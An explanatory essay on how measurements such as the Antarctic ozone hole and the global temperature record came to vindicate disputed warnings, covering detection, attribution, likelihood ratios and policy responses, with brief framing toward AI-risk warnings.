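# Physical signals that vindicated warnings of catastrophe, and what could do the same for AI risk

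## What it takes for a measurement to vindicate a warning

Experts who warn a legislature of a catastrophe usually describe something that has not happened yet. Other experts dispute the warning, and often so does an industry that would have to pay to act on it. Legislators who cannot judge the science must then decide whom to believe. In a few famous cases, a measurement later seemed to end the argument. Scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, thermometers recorded a warming planet, and COVID-19 case counts doubled every few days. Some researchers now warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and their warnings face the same kind of dispute.

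Whether a measurement could settle that dispute as well depends partly on what the earlier measurements did. Popular accounts of them tend to merge three separate events: an instrument records a change, somebody establishes the cause, and people with the power to act come to believe it, which may happen years later or too late.

### Signal, detection, attribution and lead time

A *signal* is an observation that people on both sides of a dispute can check, and that is more likely if the warning is right than if it is wrong. Suppose one tenant says that their building is on fire and another says that it isn't. A smoke alarm going off in the hallway is a signal, because both tenants can hear it and alarms go off more often in burning buildings than in others. A smell that only the first tenant notices doesn't qualify, even if he is sincere, because the other tenant can't check it.

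Climate scientists use "signal" more narrowly. In the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, the signal is the change in climate and the "noise" is natural or internal variation. According to the IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), a signal "emerges" when its ratio to the noise passes a set threshold, such as 1 or 2.

*Detection* means showing that a change is real, and not measurement error or ordinary variation. *Attribution* means showing what caused it. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) defines both formally for climate research. Researchers have detected a change when the chance that internal variability alone produced it is small, for example under 10%, and they don't need to explain the change. To attribute it, they must weigh the contributions of several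 possible causes and state how confident they are. They must also watch for confounding factors, which are influences on the outcome that the study did not account for.

A real signal can be attributed to the wrong cause. NIST (2008), the US government's standards institute, tested smoke alarms in real homes and found that ionization alarms, one of the two common household types, tended to go off in the early stages of some cooking, before there was any noticeable smoke. The alarms had correctly detected particles in the air, but a tenant who concluded that the building was burning would have been wrong about the source. The tenant can check by walking into the kitchen. Climate scientists cannot run the controlled experiments on the climate system that, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) pointed out, unequivocal attribution would require. They have to argue from how well the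 observed change fits the proposed cause.

*Lead time* is the time between a signal's acceptance and the point after which action can no longer prevent the harm. With a smoke alarm, it starts when the tenant believes the alarm, which may be some time after it sounds. Its length depends on the fire as well as on the alarm. The alarms that NIST tested were about as sensitive as those in similar tests from 1975, but flaming fires made the home untenable in 3 minutes on average, compared with 17 minutes in the earlier tests. Part of the difference may come from the criteria that NIST used for "untenable", but the fires also clearly grew faster. A one-minute delay in believing the alarm would use up a third of that time in the newer tests and about a seventeenth in the older ones.

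Believing a warning does not by itself get people to safety. *Early warning system*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes official communication of the warning and preparedness to respond to it in its definition, and notes that if one component fails, the whole system could fail.

### Three things that "vindicated" can mean

A disputed warning is *vindicated* when people accept it because of a later signal. The term is of little use unless we specify who accepted which claim.

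Suppose a tenant warns his landlord that the old wiring behind the kitchen will start a fire that destroys the building. Months later, the kitchen catches fire, so part of his prediction has come true. If the fire inspector traces the fire to a pan of oil, the cause he proposed has not been confirmed. If the inspector traces it to the wiring, but firefighters put it out in ten minutes, the cause is confirmed and the predicted scale of harm remains an open question.

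Scale is the hardest of these claims to confirm in time. A signal that arrives early enough to be useful is, almost by definition, smaller than the catastrophe, so people have to extrapolate from it. If the landlord rewires the kitchen and prevents the fire, a sceptic can still say that the tenant exaggerated.

A warning is better treated as a chain of claims than as a single claim. Hegerl and colleagues advise researchers who attribute a change in several steps to assign a level of confidence to each step. They expect confidence in the overall result to be about the same as in the weakest step, or lower. They use coral reefs as an example. Rising carbon dioxide in the air lowers the pH of seawater and the concentration of carbonate ions in it. This follows from well-understood chemistry, and field measurements have verified it. Experiments also link carbonate levels to how fast corals build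 their skeletons, but those results vary more. Researchers then found that skeleton-building had declined across more than 300 coral colonies on the Great Barrier Reef, which fitted the warning about ocean chemistry. But the sea had also warmed over the same period, and the decline alone could not show how much each influence had contributed.

### How far a signal should move people

Doctors have a standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is, the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability of a test result in a patient who has the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in a patient who does not. To update the probability that a patient has the disease, one converts it into odds (1% is odds of 1 to 99), multiplies by the ratio, and converts back.

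Suppose a witness puts the probability of a catastrophe at 50% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both observe a signal that they agree is ten times more likely if the warning is true than if it is false. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The witness's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

| | Before the signal | After a signal with ratio 10 | After a signal with ratio 100 |
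|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | about 9% | about 50% |
| Witness | 50% | about 91% | about 99% |

Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the weaker signal widens the gap between them from 49 to 82 percentage points, and even the stronger signal only brings it back to about 49. The witness's odds are still 99 times the sceptic's, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. For the sceptic to reach 90%, the ratio would have to be 891. So a strong signal can still leave people far apart, and a sceptic who remains unconvinced after seeing it is not necessarily being stubborn or dishonest.

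In *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) describe ratios above 10 as giving a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease. They give the example of a laser scan for glaucoma with a ratio of 20, because about 60% of people with the disease get the result in question and about 3% of people without it do. For a patient with no known risk beyond the 2.5% prevalence in the population, this result raises the probability of glaucoma to 38% by their arithmetic, or 34% without intermediate rounding. They add that this is worse than a coin toss and no basis for a diagnosis.

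The patient's probability of being ill rises above 98% after multiplying the likelihood ratios for three findings: raised pressure in the eye (6.25), a damaged optic disc (20) and the scan result (20). Several moderate signals together can justify a level of confidence that one strong signal cannot. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the patient is ill. That is doubtful here, because the disc examination and the scan both look for damage to the same nerve fibres. The same caution applies when pieces of evidence for a catastrophe share a source or an assumption.

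A bigger difference between the clinic and the hearing room is where the ratio comes from. Researchers know the 60% and the 3% because they have scanned many people whose diagnosis they already knew. Nobody has a sample of worlds in which a disputed catastrophe did or did not follow, so the ratio in a hearing is a matter of judgement. A sceptic may reply that he expected to see the same thing anyway. For him the ratio is then close to 1, and he has almost no reason to change his mind.

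### Four audiences

It follows that "the measurement convinced people" is usually too vague to be true or false. At least four audiences may accept a claim at different times:

- Specialists can examine the instrument and its errors, and they may accept that a change is real long before they agree on its cause.
- The industry concerned knows its own products better than outsiders do, and acceptance may cost it money.
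- Legislators mostly depend on testimony, and have to decide whether to act as well as what to believe.
- The public learns of the matter largely through the news, unless the harm is visible from where people live.

These audiences start from different probabilities and need different amounts of certainty, because they use the answer differently. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a doctor may want to be more than 90% sure before starting treatment for glaucoma, and say that the required level varies with the disease, the examiner and the patient. A 34% chance of glaucoma is too low for a diagnosis, but it is a very good reason to examine the eye properly. Similarly, a legislature might reasonably pay for monitoring, or even restrict a product, when the probability of harm is too low for scientists to call it a finding.

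Experts and the public may differ in how much a successful prediction impresses them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill complained in 1843 that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not lay much stress on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the long debate that followed, which bears on how much credibility someone gains by giving a warning before the evidence arrives.

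### Why it matters that the warning came first

The best-known argument for prediction comes from Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957). In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper came to think this ease was a defect. Adler could have explained equally well why one man drowns a child and why another dies trying to save one, so neither man's behaviour could count in the theory's favour.

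Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun should appear displaced by a small, calculable amount. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the plates with photographs taken at night. A definite failure to find the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it results from a "risky" prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He contrasted this with the soothsayer's trick of predicting things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly go wrong. A witness who tells a committee that a technology will have grave consequences runs almost no risk of being refuted, unless they also say which quantity will change, in which direction and in which decade.

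Interpreting even the eclipse results took some judgement about the instruments. Two of the three sets of results supported Einstein. The astronomers discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least one historian doubts that they had good enough grounds.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, puts the demand in statistical terms. On her account, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that it would *not* have passed the test so well if it were false. She argues that a likelihood ratio cannot capture the second condition, because the ratio is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis beforehand or built it to fit the data. After any event, one can propose that it had to happen. This empty hypothesis gives the event a probability of 100%, so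 if the sceptic's view gave it 1%, the ratio favours the empty hypothesis by 100 to 1.

She also objects that a ratio compares only two hypotheses. Seeing one white swan favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, but it barely tests the 90% figure. Likewise, a measurement that rules out "nothing is happening" may give very little support to the witness's particular account.

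Not everyone accepts this. Many Bayesians, who treat evidence as a reason to update probabilities, would give the made-to-fit rival a tiny starting probability and see no need for an additional rule. John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who commit themselves in advance usually have independent grounds for what they say, and that the support for their claims comes from those grounds.

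Patrick Maher's thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the best case for a middle position. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both now assert the same list on the same evidence, but most people would trust the second person about the hundredth flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is less than one in a billion billion billion, so she almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody can tell what it is.

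On this reading, a successful prediction is mainly evidence about the person who made it. Specialists who can inspect the grounds for a warning need that evidence less. Legislators need it a great deal, since they can check the date on a transcript but not the atmospheric chemistry. The record has to be genuine. *State of the field*, a 2013 review of the question, cites the view that falsely claiming to have predicted a result is a form of dishonesty similar to fabricating the result.

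The ozone hole, the temperature record and the COVID-19 counts are good evidence of how people come to accept a warning, but they don't show how often warnings are right, since they are famous partly because the warnings held up. Experts issue many warnings, and anyone who collects only those that came true will find remarkable foresight. A study described in the encyclopedia illustrates the same problem. It compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations, as any search through that many pairs probably would.

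### Four questions for each case

1. Did anyone predict the observation, in words definite enough to fail, or did the explanation come after the data?
2. Did anyone attribute it, and how long after its detection?
3. Who accepted it, which part of the warning did they accept, and when?
4. How much lead time remained once the people able to act had accepted it?

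## The Antarctic ozone hole: a direct measurement that no model had predicted

Most of the atmosphere's ozone lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause more skin cancers and cataracts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that a family of common industrial gases would deplete it. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring.

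Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed to limit the gases responsible before scientists had established what was causing it. People often tell the story in the wrong order, as a warning followed by proof and then a treaty.

### The warning of 1974

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam because they don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, who led the US side in the later treaty talks, told the Senate that CFCs had passed all the customary industrial safety tests, but nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up.

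Molina and Rowland's warning was a chain of claims. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain doesn't wash them out, so they accumulate. They drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom and turns back into chlorine, which can go on to destroy more ozone. Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had described this kind of chain reaction a year before Molina and Rowland found a large source of chlorine at that height, but they knew of no such source themselves.

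It was easy to check whether CFCs stayed in the air. Douglass, Newman and Solomon note in *The Antarctic ozone hole* (2014) that James Lovelock and colleagues had measured the two most common CFCs in the air in 1971 and found that almost all of what had ever been produced was still there. The effect on ozone was much harder to check. The cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only where ultraviolet light is strong, so scientists expected the loss to show first at an altitude of about 40 km. There is little ozone at that height, so the total above any point on the ground would barely change.

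*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite measurements, gives the expected global loss as about 1% per decade. Ozone varies a lot naturally, and instruments drift, so researchers didn't expect to detect such a change for a decade or longer. A 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences projected a similar loss of 5–9% over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate.

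The warning was specific enough to be proven wrong, but testing it would take years. In the meantime, the United States ended the use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. World CFC production dipped, then began to climb again in the early 1980s.

### What the British team measured

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley, a station on the Antarctic coast at 76° south, since 1956, using a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument designed in the 1920s. Shanklin explains in *Back to Basics* that the instrument compares two wavelengths of sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The ratio of their intensities gives the total ozone overhead to within a few percent. Scientists express the result in Dobson units (DU). A typical value is 300 DU, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at ground level.

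Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, and one of his jobs was to work through a backlog of handwritten readings. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he doubted that spray cans could harm the ozone layer. To reassure visitors at an open day, he compared the latest values with older ones, expecting them to be the same. The latest values were lower, and the decline continued as he worked through more years.

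The British team hesitated to publish. NASA had satellites over Antarctica and had announced nothing, so the team worried that its own instrument was at fault (EBSCO, *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*). Ozone values then fell further in 1983 and 1984, and a second British station about a thousand miles away showed a smaller decrease. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the loss in *Nature* in May 1985.

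Halley had typically recorded about 300 DU at the end of winter. In October 1983 the value fell below 200 DU for the first time. Accounts of the overall loss range from about 30% to Benedick's 40%, and much of the difference probably comes from the years compared. Susan Solomon and colleagues (1986) found in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that average October ozone was 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73. Ozone was still falling during 1980–84, so using only the final year would show a larger loss.

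Whichever figure one uses, the loss was far greater than anyone had forecast. It also differed from the forecasts in location and height, and it was confined to one season. Farman and colleagues pointed out that the usual forecasts came from one-dimensional models of the atmosphere at 30° north, and that people had accepted these forecasts by default as estimates for the whole globe.

The circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, so Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin looked for a chemical cause. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine. Later work showed that they were right about chlorine and the cold, but that other reactions mattered more than the ones they emphasised.

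The 1985 paper was very strong evidence that something was wrong with the ozone layer, but much weaker evidence that Molina and Rowland were right about the cause. Their theory, as scientists then modelled it, gave no reason to expect a hole over Antarctica. A sceptic could reasonably say that the hole was about as likely whether the theory was true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1), or even that it counted against the models.

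### Why the satellite data came late

A popular story about NASA's part in this illustrates overconfidence in models, but it is mostly wrong. In the version Benedick gave the Senate, the satellites' computers had automatically rejected the low readings as errors, and scientists discovered this only later.

According to Bhartia and McPeters, NASA's processing method relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering total ozone from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software couldn't reliably process readings far below that range, so it flagged them but did not delete them. Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. They noticed the mass of flagged readings within hours.

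They first suspected a fault in the instrument, which was several years past its design life, but quickly ruled it out. They then compared the readings with the only published ground measurements available, from an American station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone levels, about twice the satellite values. But the South Pole readings were wrong. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, explains that the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The Halley data would have shown which readings were right, but the British team had not sent them to the international archive.

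The correct South Pole data for October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite data. In December 1984 the NASA team submitted a summary of its results to a conference to be held in Prague in August 1985. Farman and colleagues published their results in May 1985.

Bhartia and McPeters belonged to the team they are defending, so some caution about their account is reasonable. But the December 1984 summary predates the British paper, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that NASA found the hole only after reading about it.

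The two groups had also nearly made contact. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to report values of around 200 DU and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Staff there passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone measurements from the ground, balloons and rockets. The satellite team was at a different centre, in Maryland, and there is no record that anyone contacted it. Even if someone had, the team would not have processed the relevant data for months. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi also reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station, but few people noticed.

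A single station can measure only the ozone above it, but the NASA satellite map that appeared in Prague showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent. Rowland passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985, and the picture of a "hole" became famous.

### How scientists found the cause

By then there were three serious explanations. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, describe them in a chapter of the 1988 report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that reviewed the evidence:

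- Chlorine and bromine from man-made chemicals were destroying the ozone, helped by the special conditions over Antarctica.
- The circulation had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising from below in spring instead of ozone-rich air sinking from above.
- Solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which sank and destroyed the ozone.

Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two "reservoir" compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that don't react with ozone. The chlorine theory could therefore explain the hole only if something released the chlorine from these compounds very quickly.

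In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that thin clouds were responsible. The winter stratosphere over Antarctica gets cold enough, below about −80 °C, for cloud particles to form even in extremely dry air. The two reservoir compounds react with each other on the surface of these particles and release chlorine gas (Cl₂). When the sun returns in spring, even weak light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. The clouds also take up nitrogen compounds that would otherwise convert the chlorine back into a reservoir compound.

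This explained why the loss happened in Antarctica and in spring. Explorers had described such clouds around 1900, but chemists had paid them little attention.

The cycle that Molina and Rowland had described did not fully explain the hole, because it needs free oxygen atoms, and the low Antarctic sun produces hardly any in the lower stratosphere. In 1987 Molina and a colleague described another cycle that doesn't need them. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, and weak sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine again.

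By this point the theories made conflicting predictions about gases other than ozone, which scientists could measure. A ground expedition in 1986 found high levels of active chlorine compounds. In August and September 1987 a larger expedition flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas, Chile. One of them, an ER-2 (a research version of the U-2 spy plane), flew into the depleted region at about 18.5 km.

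Air rising from below would have carried up long-lived gases from the lower atmosphere, but levels of those gases stayed roughly constant during September while ozone fell sharply. Under the nitrogen theory, nitrogen compounds should have been abundant inside the depleted region, but the aircraft measured only 0.5 to 4 parts per billion there, compared with 8 to 12 outside.

Chlorine monoxide, however, reached 0.5 to 1 part per billion around noon, more than 100 times its level at middle latitudes. That was enough to explain how fast ozone was disappearing at that height, if chemists had understood the new cycle correctly.

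The most striking evidence was a reversal in the relationship between chlorine monoxide and ozone. In August, places with more chlorine monoxide also tended to have more ozone, but by mid-September ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. The September pattern held on small scales as well as large ones. This is what one would expect if sunlight had started a reaction in which chlorine destroys ozone, and neither rival theory gave any particular reason to expect it. Unlike the hole itself, these measurements were not compatible with all three explanations.

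Hartmann and colleagues wrote only that the evidence "strongly suggests" that chlorine chemistry contributes to the hole, with the weather setting up the conditions for it. They could not explain why chlorine monoxide fell off so sharply at lower altitudes, where ozone was also declining. Benedick remembers the panel's report as implicating CFCs "beyond dispute", stronger wording than the chapter used. Scientists met at Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988 to review the full results, and *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, a *Physics Today* article from that year, reported that the data left no doubt that CFCs were primarily responsible.

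Scientists established the cause of the ozone hole about three years after the British paper. That was fast, and it depended on existing measurements from two governments and on theories that specified what to look for.

### The treaty came before the proof

In September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production and use over roughly a decade.

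| Date | Science | Governments and industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | DuPont, the largest CFC producer, pledges to stop production if CFCs prove harmful |
| 1978 | | The United States ends CFC use in spray cans |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the loss over Halley | |
| 1986 | Solomon and colleagues propose the cloud chemistry | DuPont supports an international limit in September; treaty talks begin late in the year |
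| August–September 1987 | Aircraft measure chlorine monoxide and ozone | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol in September |
| October 1987 | Scientists have preliminary aircraft results | |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | The US Senate approves the treaty; DuPont announces a phase-out |
| May 1988 | Scientists review the full aircraft results at Snowmass | |

The attribution of the hole to CFCs can't have caused the treaty, then. Whether the hole itself did is a harder question.

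Benedick plays down the hole's influence on the talks. He says most scientists at the time regarded it as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over middle latitudes, where most people live. He says governments accepted real costs to guard against a danger that rested on theory. Bhartia and McPeters similarly say that plans to phase out the chemicals had begun before the discovery, and that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing.

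UKRI, the public body that funds British research, including the Antarctic Survey, disagrees and says the discovery "led directly" to the Montreal Protocol. It cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if Shanklin, Farman and Gardiner had not discovered the hole when they did.

That estimate is hard to accept as stated. NASA had the same finding by December 1984 and presented it in August 1985, so if the British team had never published, the world would probably have learned of the hole about three months later. Gavin makes the same point, and adds that the South Pole and Japanese groups would have seen it too. Five to ten years might be a fair guess at the delay only if *nobody* had found the hole.

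Benedick's account also calls for caution. He got the satellite story wrong and wrongly told the Senate that the Halley readings came from balloons. He also used his testimony to draw lessons for climate policy, and a treaty signed on theory alone makes a better precedent for acting early. Still, he was at the negotiations and was well placed to report what the negotiators thought they knew.

DuPont's conduct supports him. In September 1986 the company issued a statement backing an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. Its stated reasons were that CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level, that every model now predicted significant ozone loss if high growth continued for long enough, and that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. The statement said that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and it didn't mention Antarctica,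 although the British paper was already 16 months old. Kevin Fay, an industry representative, later told Congress that companies had changed their minds after taking part in a 1986 international assessment of the science.

The hole may still have affected the negotiations. Diplomats would have read about it in the newspapers, and Douglass and colleagues call the ozone losses a "vivid backdrop" to the talks. People could now see a picture of a danger that had previously been a curve on a graph. The most defensible reading is that the theory and the assessments brought governments into negotiations, while the hole made it harder for them to leave without an agreement. Nobody knows how much time it saved. One treaty also can't show how often shocks lead to treaties, which researchers have tried to establish by comparing cases.

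Attribution had a much clearer effect on what came after the signing. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to the end of 1995. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

### DuPont changes its mind

By 1988 DuPont sold about a quarter of the world's CFCs, worth around $600 million a year. In 1974 it had promised to stop making them if they were found to be harmful. The promise resembled what people now call an if-then commitment, which some AI companies have made.

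On 22 February 1988, three US senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to remind DuPont of its pledge. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but said that the evidence did not at that moment "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

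The Ozone Trends Panel had reported in between. Its findings on Antarctica get most of the attention now, but company officials said the decisive news was an ozone loss of up to 3% since 1969 over densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. By the company's own analysis, the Montreal treaty would still let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century.

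This is a little surprising, because when Heckert wrote his letter, the world had known about the Antarctic hole for almost three years and the aircraft results had been public for about five months. Neither had changed his mind, but a loss of a few percent, which scientists could only extract by re-analysing decades of data, apparently did. That loss was much closer to the gradual global decline that Molina and Rowland had originally warned about, and it affected places where DuPont's customers lived.

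DuPont may have had other reasons too. It had complained in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation gave companies an incentive to develop substitutes, and a binding treaty now provided one. It may also have been concerned about competitors and wanted to placate senators. Company officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, but when they toured the Senate to explain the new policy, they did not visit Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

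The pledge did not specify what would count as harm, how strong the evidence had to be, or who would judge, so DuPont could say on 4 March that it stood by its promise and that the condition had not been met. The pledge also set no deadline for stopping. Even the announcement of 24 March gave no end date, only a hope that substitutes for refrigeration would be ready within about five years. Still, the pledge gave the senators a specific commitment that they could publicly hold the company to.

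### Nothing visible, then a collapse

The natural level of chlorine over Antarctica was about 0.6 parts per billion. Benedick told the Senate that chlorine had more than tripled, to over 2 parts per billion, before it had any visible effect on ozone, which then began to collapse.

The change looked abrupt in the satellite record. Average October ozone between 70° and 80° south, as reported in the chapter by Hartmann and colleagues, barely changed from 337 DU in 1972 to 333 DU in 1979, then fell to 240 DU by 1984.

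A possible explanation lies in the balance between chlorine and nitrogen. Nitrogen dioxide can trap active chlorine by turning it back into chlorine nitrate, one of the harmless reservoirs. Steven Wofsy and colleagues worked through the cloud reactions and found that, overall, each molecule of hydrogen chloride uses up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide:

HCl + 2 NO₂ + 2 O₃ → ClNO₃ + HNO₃ + 2 O₂

As long as there are more than two nitrogen dioxide molecules for every hydrogen chloride molecule, the nitrogen dioxide can bind the chlorine that the clouds release, and extra chlorine has little effect. Once there is more hydrogen chloride than that, the nitrogen dioxide runs out first, the remaining chlorine stays active, and ozone loss speeds up sharply.

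Benedick's version is probably too neat. In retrospect, Shanklin sees the first signs of depletion in the mid-1970s, and the Halley record suggests that ozone was somewhat lower in that decade than before. Hartmann and colleagues thought natural variation was too large to tell how much had been lost by then. They also noted that nobody had yet modelled the past 20 years quantitatively, and that cooling polar air might also have contributed. So "no visible effect" may partly mean that natural variation hid the early effect.

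Either way, measurements of Antarctic ozone alone would have given little reason to worry until the late 1970s, and so very little notice of the harm. CFCs had been measurably rising for years by then, and the theory that they destroy ozone made that rise alarming.

The delay also made the damage slow to reverse. Air takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics through the stratosphere to the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, and the two most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about 52 and 102 years on average. When the hole appeared, decades of further holes were already unavoidable. By March 1988, chlorine was at about 3 parts per billion and still rising. Scientists had concluded by then that it would have to fall back to about 2 for the Antarctic ozone to recover.

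The signal came too late to prevent the ozone hole in the Antarctic spring, but it left several decades to prevent something much worse. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which there is no treaty and emissions of CFCs and halons (related gases that contain bromine) grow by 3% a year. By 2060, the simulation shows large ozone losses over the entire globe.

### Congress reopens the question

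In September 1995 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the science justified ending CFC production that December. By then, scientists had considered the cause of the ozone hole settled for seven years.

The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, said he wanted to hear from both sides equally. Two other Republicans, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, had introduced bills to slow or cancel the phase-out. *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), a report by the American Institute of Physics, describes the exchanges. The physicist Fred Singer testified that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". Sallie Baliunas, of the George C. Marshall Institute, said people had discouraged her from research that might contradict the accepted theory. Robert Watson, who had chaired the Ozone Trends Panel and now worked at the White House, answered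 that hundreds of scientists, including some who had started as sceptics, had written and reviewed the assessments.

In 1995 Fay, who represented the industry that had fought the warning, supported Watson before legislators who doubted it. He said that in 1980 companies had believed rigorous analysis would eventually disprove the theory.

The critics' one specific complaint was about NASA's announcement in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. They argued that it had frightened the government into bringing forward the deadline. Watson denied that the announcement was wrong or had been decisive. No hole on the Antarctic scale appeared in the north. According to Douglass and colleagues, as of 2014 nobody had recorded Arctic ozone below 180 DU, a level that was routine over Antarctica. The main reason for the difference is that the Arctic stratosphere is warmer.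 The dispute over NASA's announcement concerned a separate, more recent forecast and had no bearing on what the aircraft had found in 1987.

Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that same year with Paul Crutzen. Specialists considered Molina and Rowland fully vindicated, and developed countries ended CFC production well before the original deadline of 2000. Some of the legislators responsible for the policy had still not accepted the science. The 1987 measurements gave them no particular reason to, because these legislators could not evaluate chlorine monoxide readings any better than the original theory.

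### The ozone layer in 2025 and 2026

The hole still opens every spring, though in 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Balloons over the South Pole measured a low of 147 Dobson units on 6 October 2025, compared with the record low of 92 in October 2006. By contrast, Steinbrecht (2026) reports significant chemical ozone loss over the Arctic early in 2025 and very low ozone over Eurasia in February and March, after an unusually strong polar winter. He does not expect the ozone layer to recover fully for another few decades.

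A single small hole is weak evidence of recovery. The 2012 hole was among the smallest in 20 years, but chlorine had fallen by less than 5% since the record hole of 2006. Douglass and colleagues attributed the difference in size to a warmer winter.

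## The temperature record: a trend drawn out of noise

The ozone hole was so deep that a single station could detect it within a few years. Global warming is much harder to detect because the planet's average temperature rises by only about two hundredths of a degree a year, and it can rise or fall by several times that amount from one year to the next.

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that the warming was already distinguishable from this noise and that greenhouse gases were causing it. Washington was in a heatwave, with temperatures above 38 °C, and much of the Midwest was in drought. Most climate scientists expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet eventually, but many thought Hansen had spoken too soon.

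### What the "99 percent" covered

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made three claims:

- The earth was warmer than at any time in the roughly 100 years of instrumental measurements.
- The warming was large enough to ascribe to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
- The greenhouse effect was already changing the odds of extremes such as summer heatwaves.

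His "99 percent" applied only to detection, meaning whether the warming was real. By 1987 the world was almost 0.4 °C warmer than its 1950–1980 average, and he put the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1%. He called the case for attributing the warming to the greenhouse effect "very strong" but gave no number. He argued that the measured warming was about as large as his model predicted. Some finer details also fitted, though he warned that in all of them the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge".

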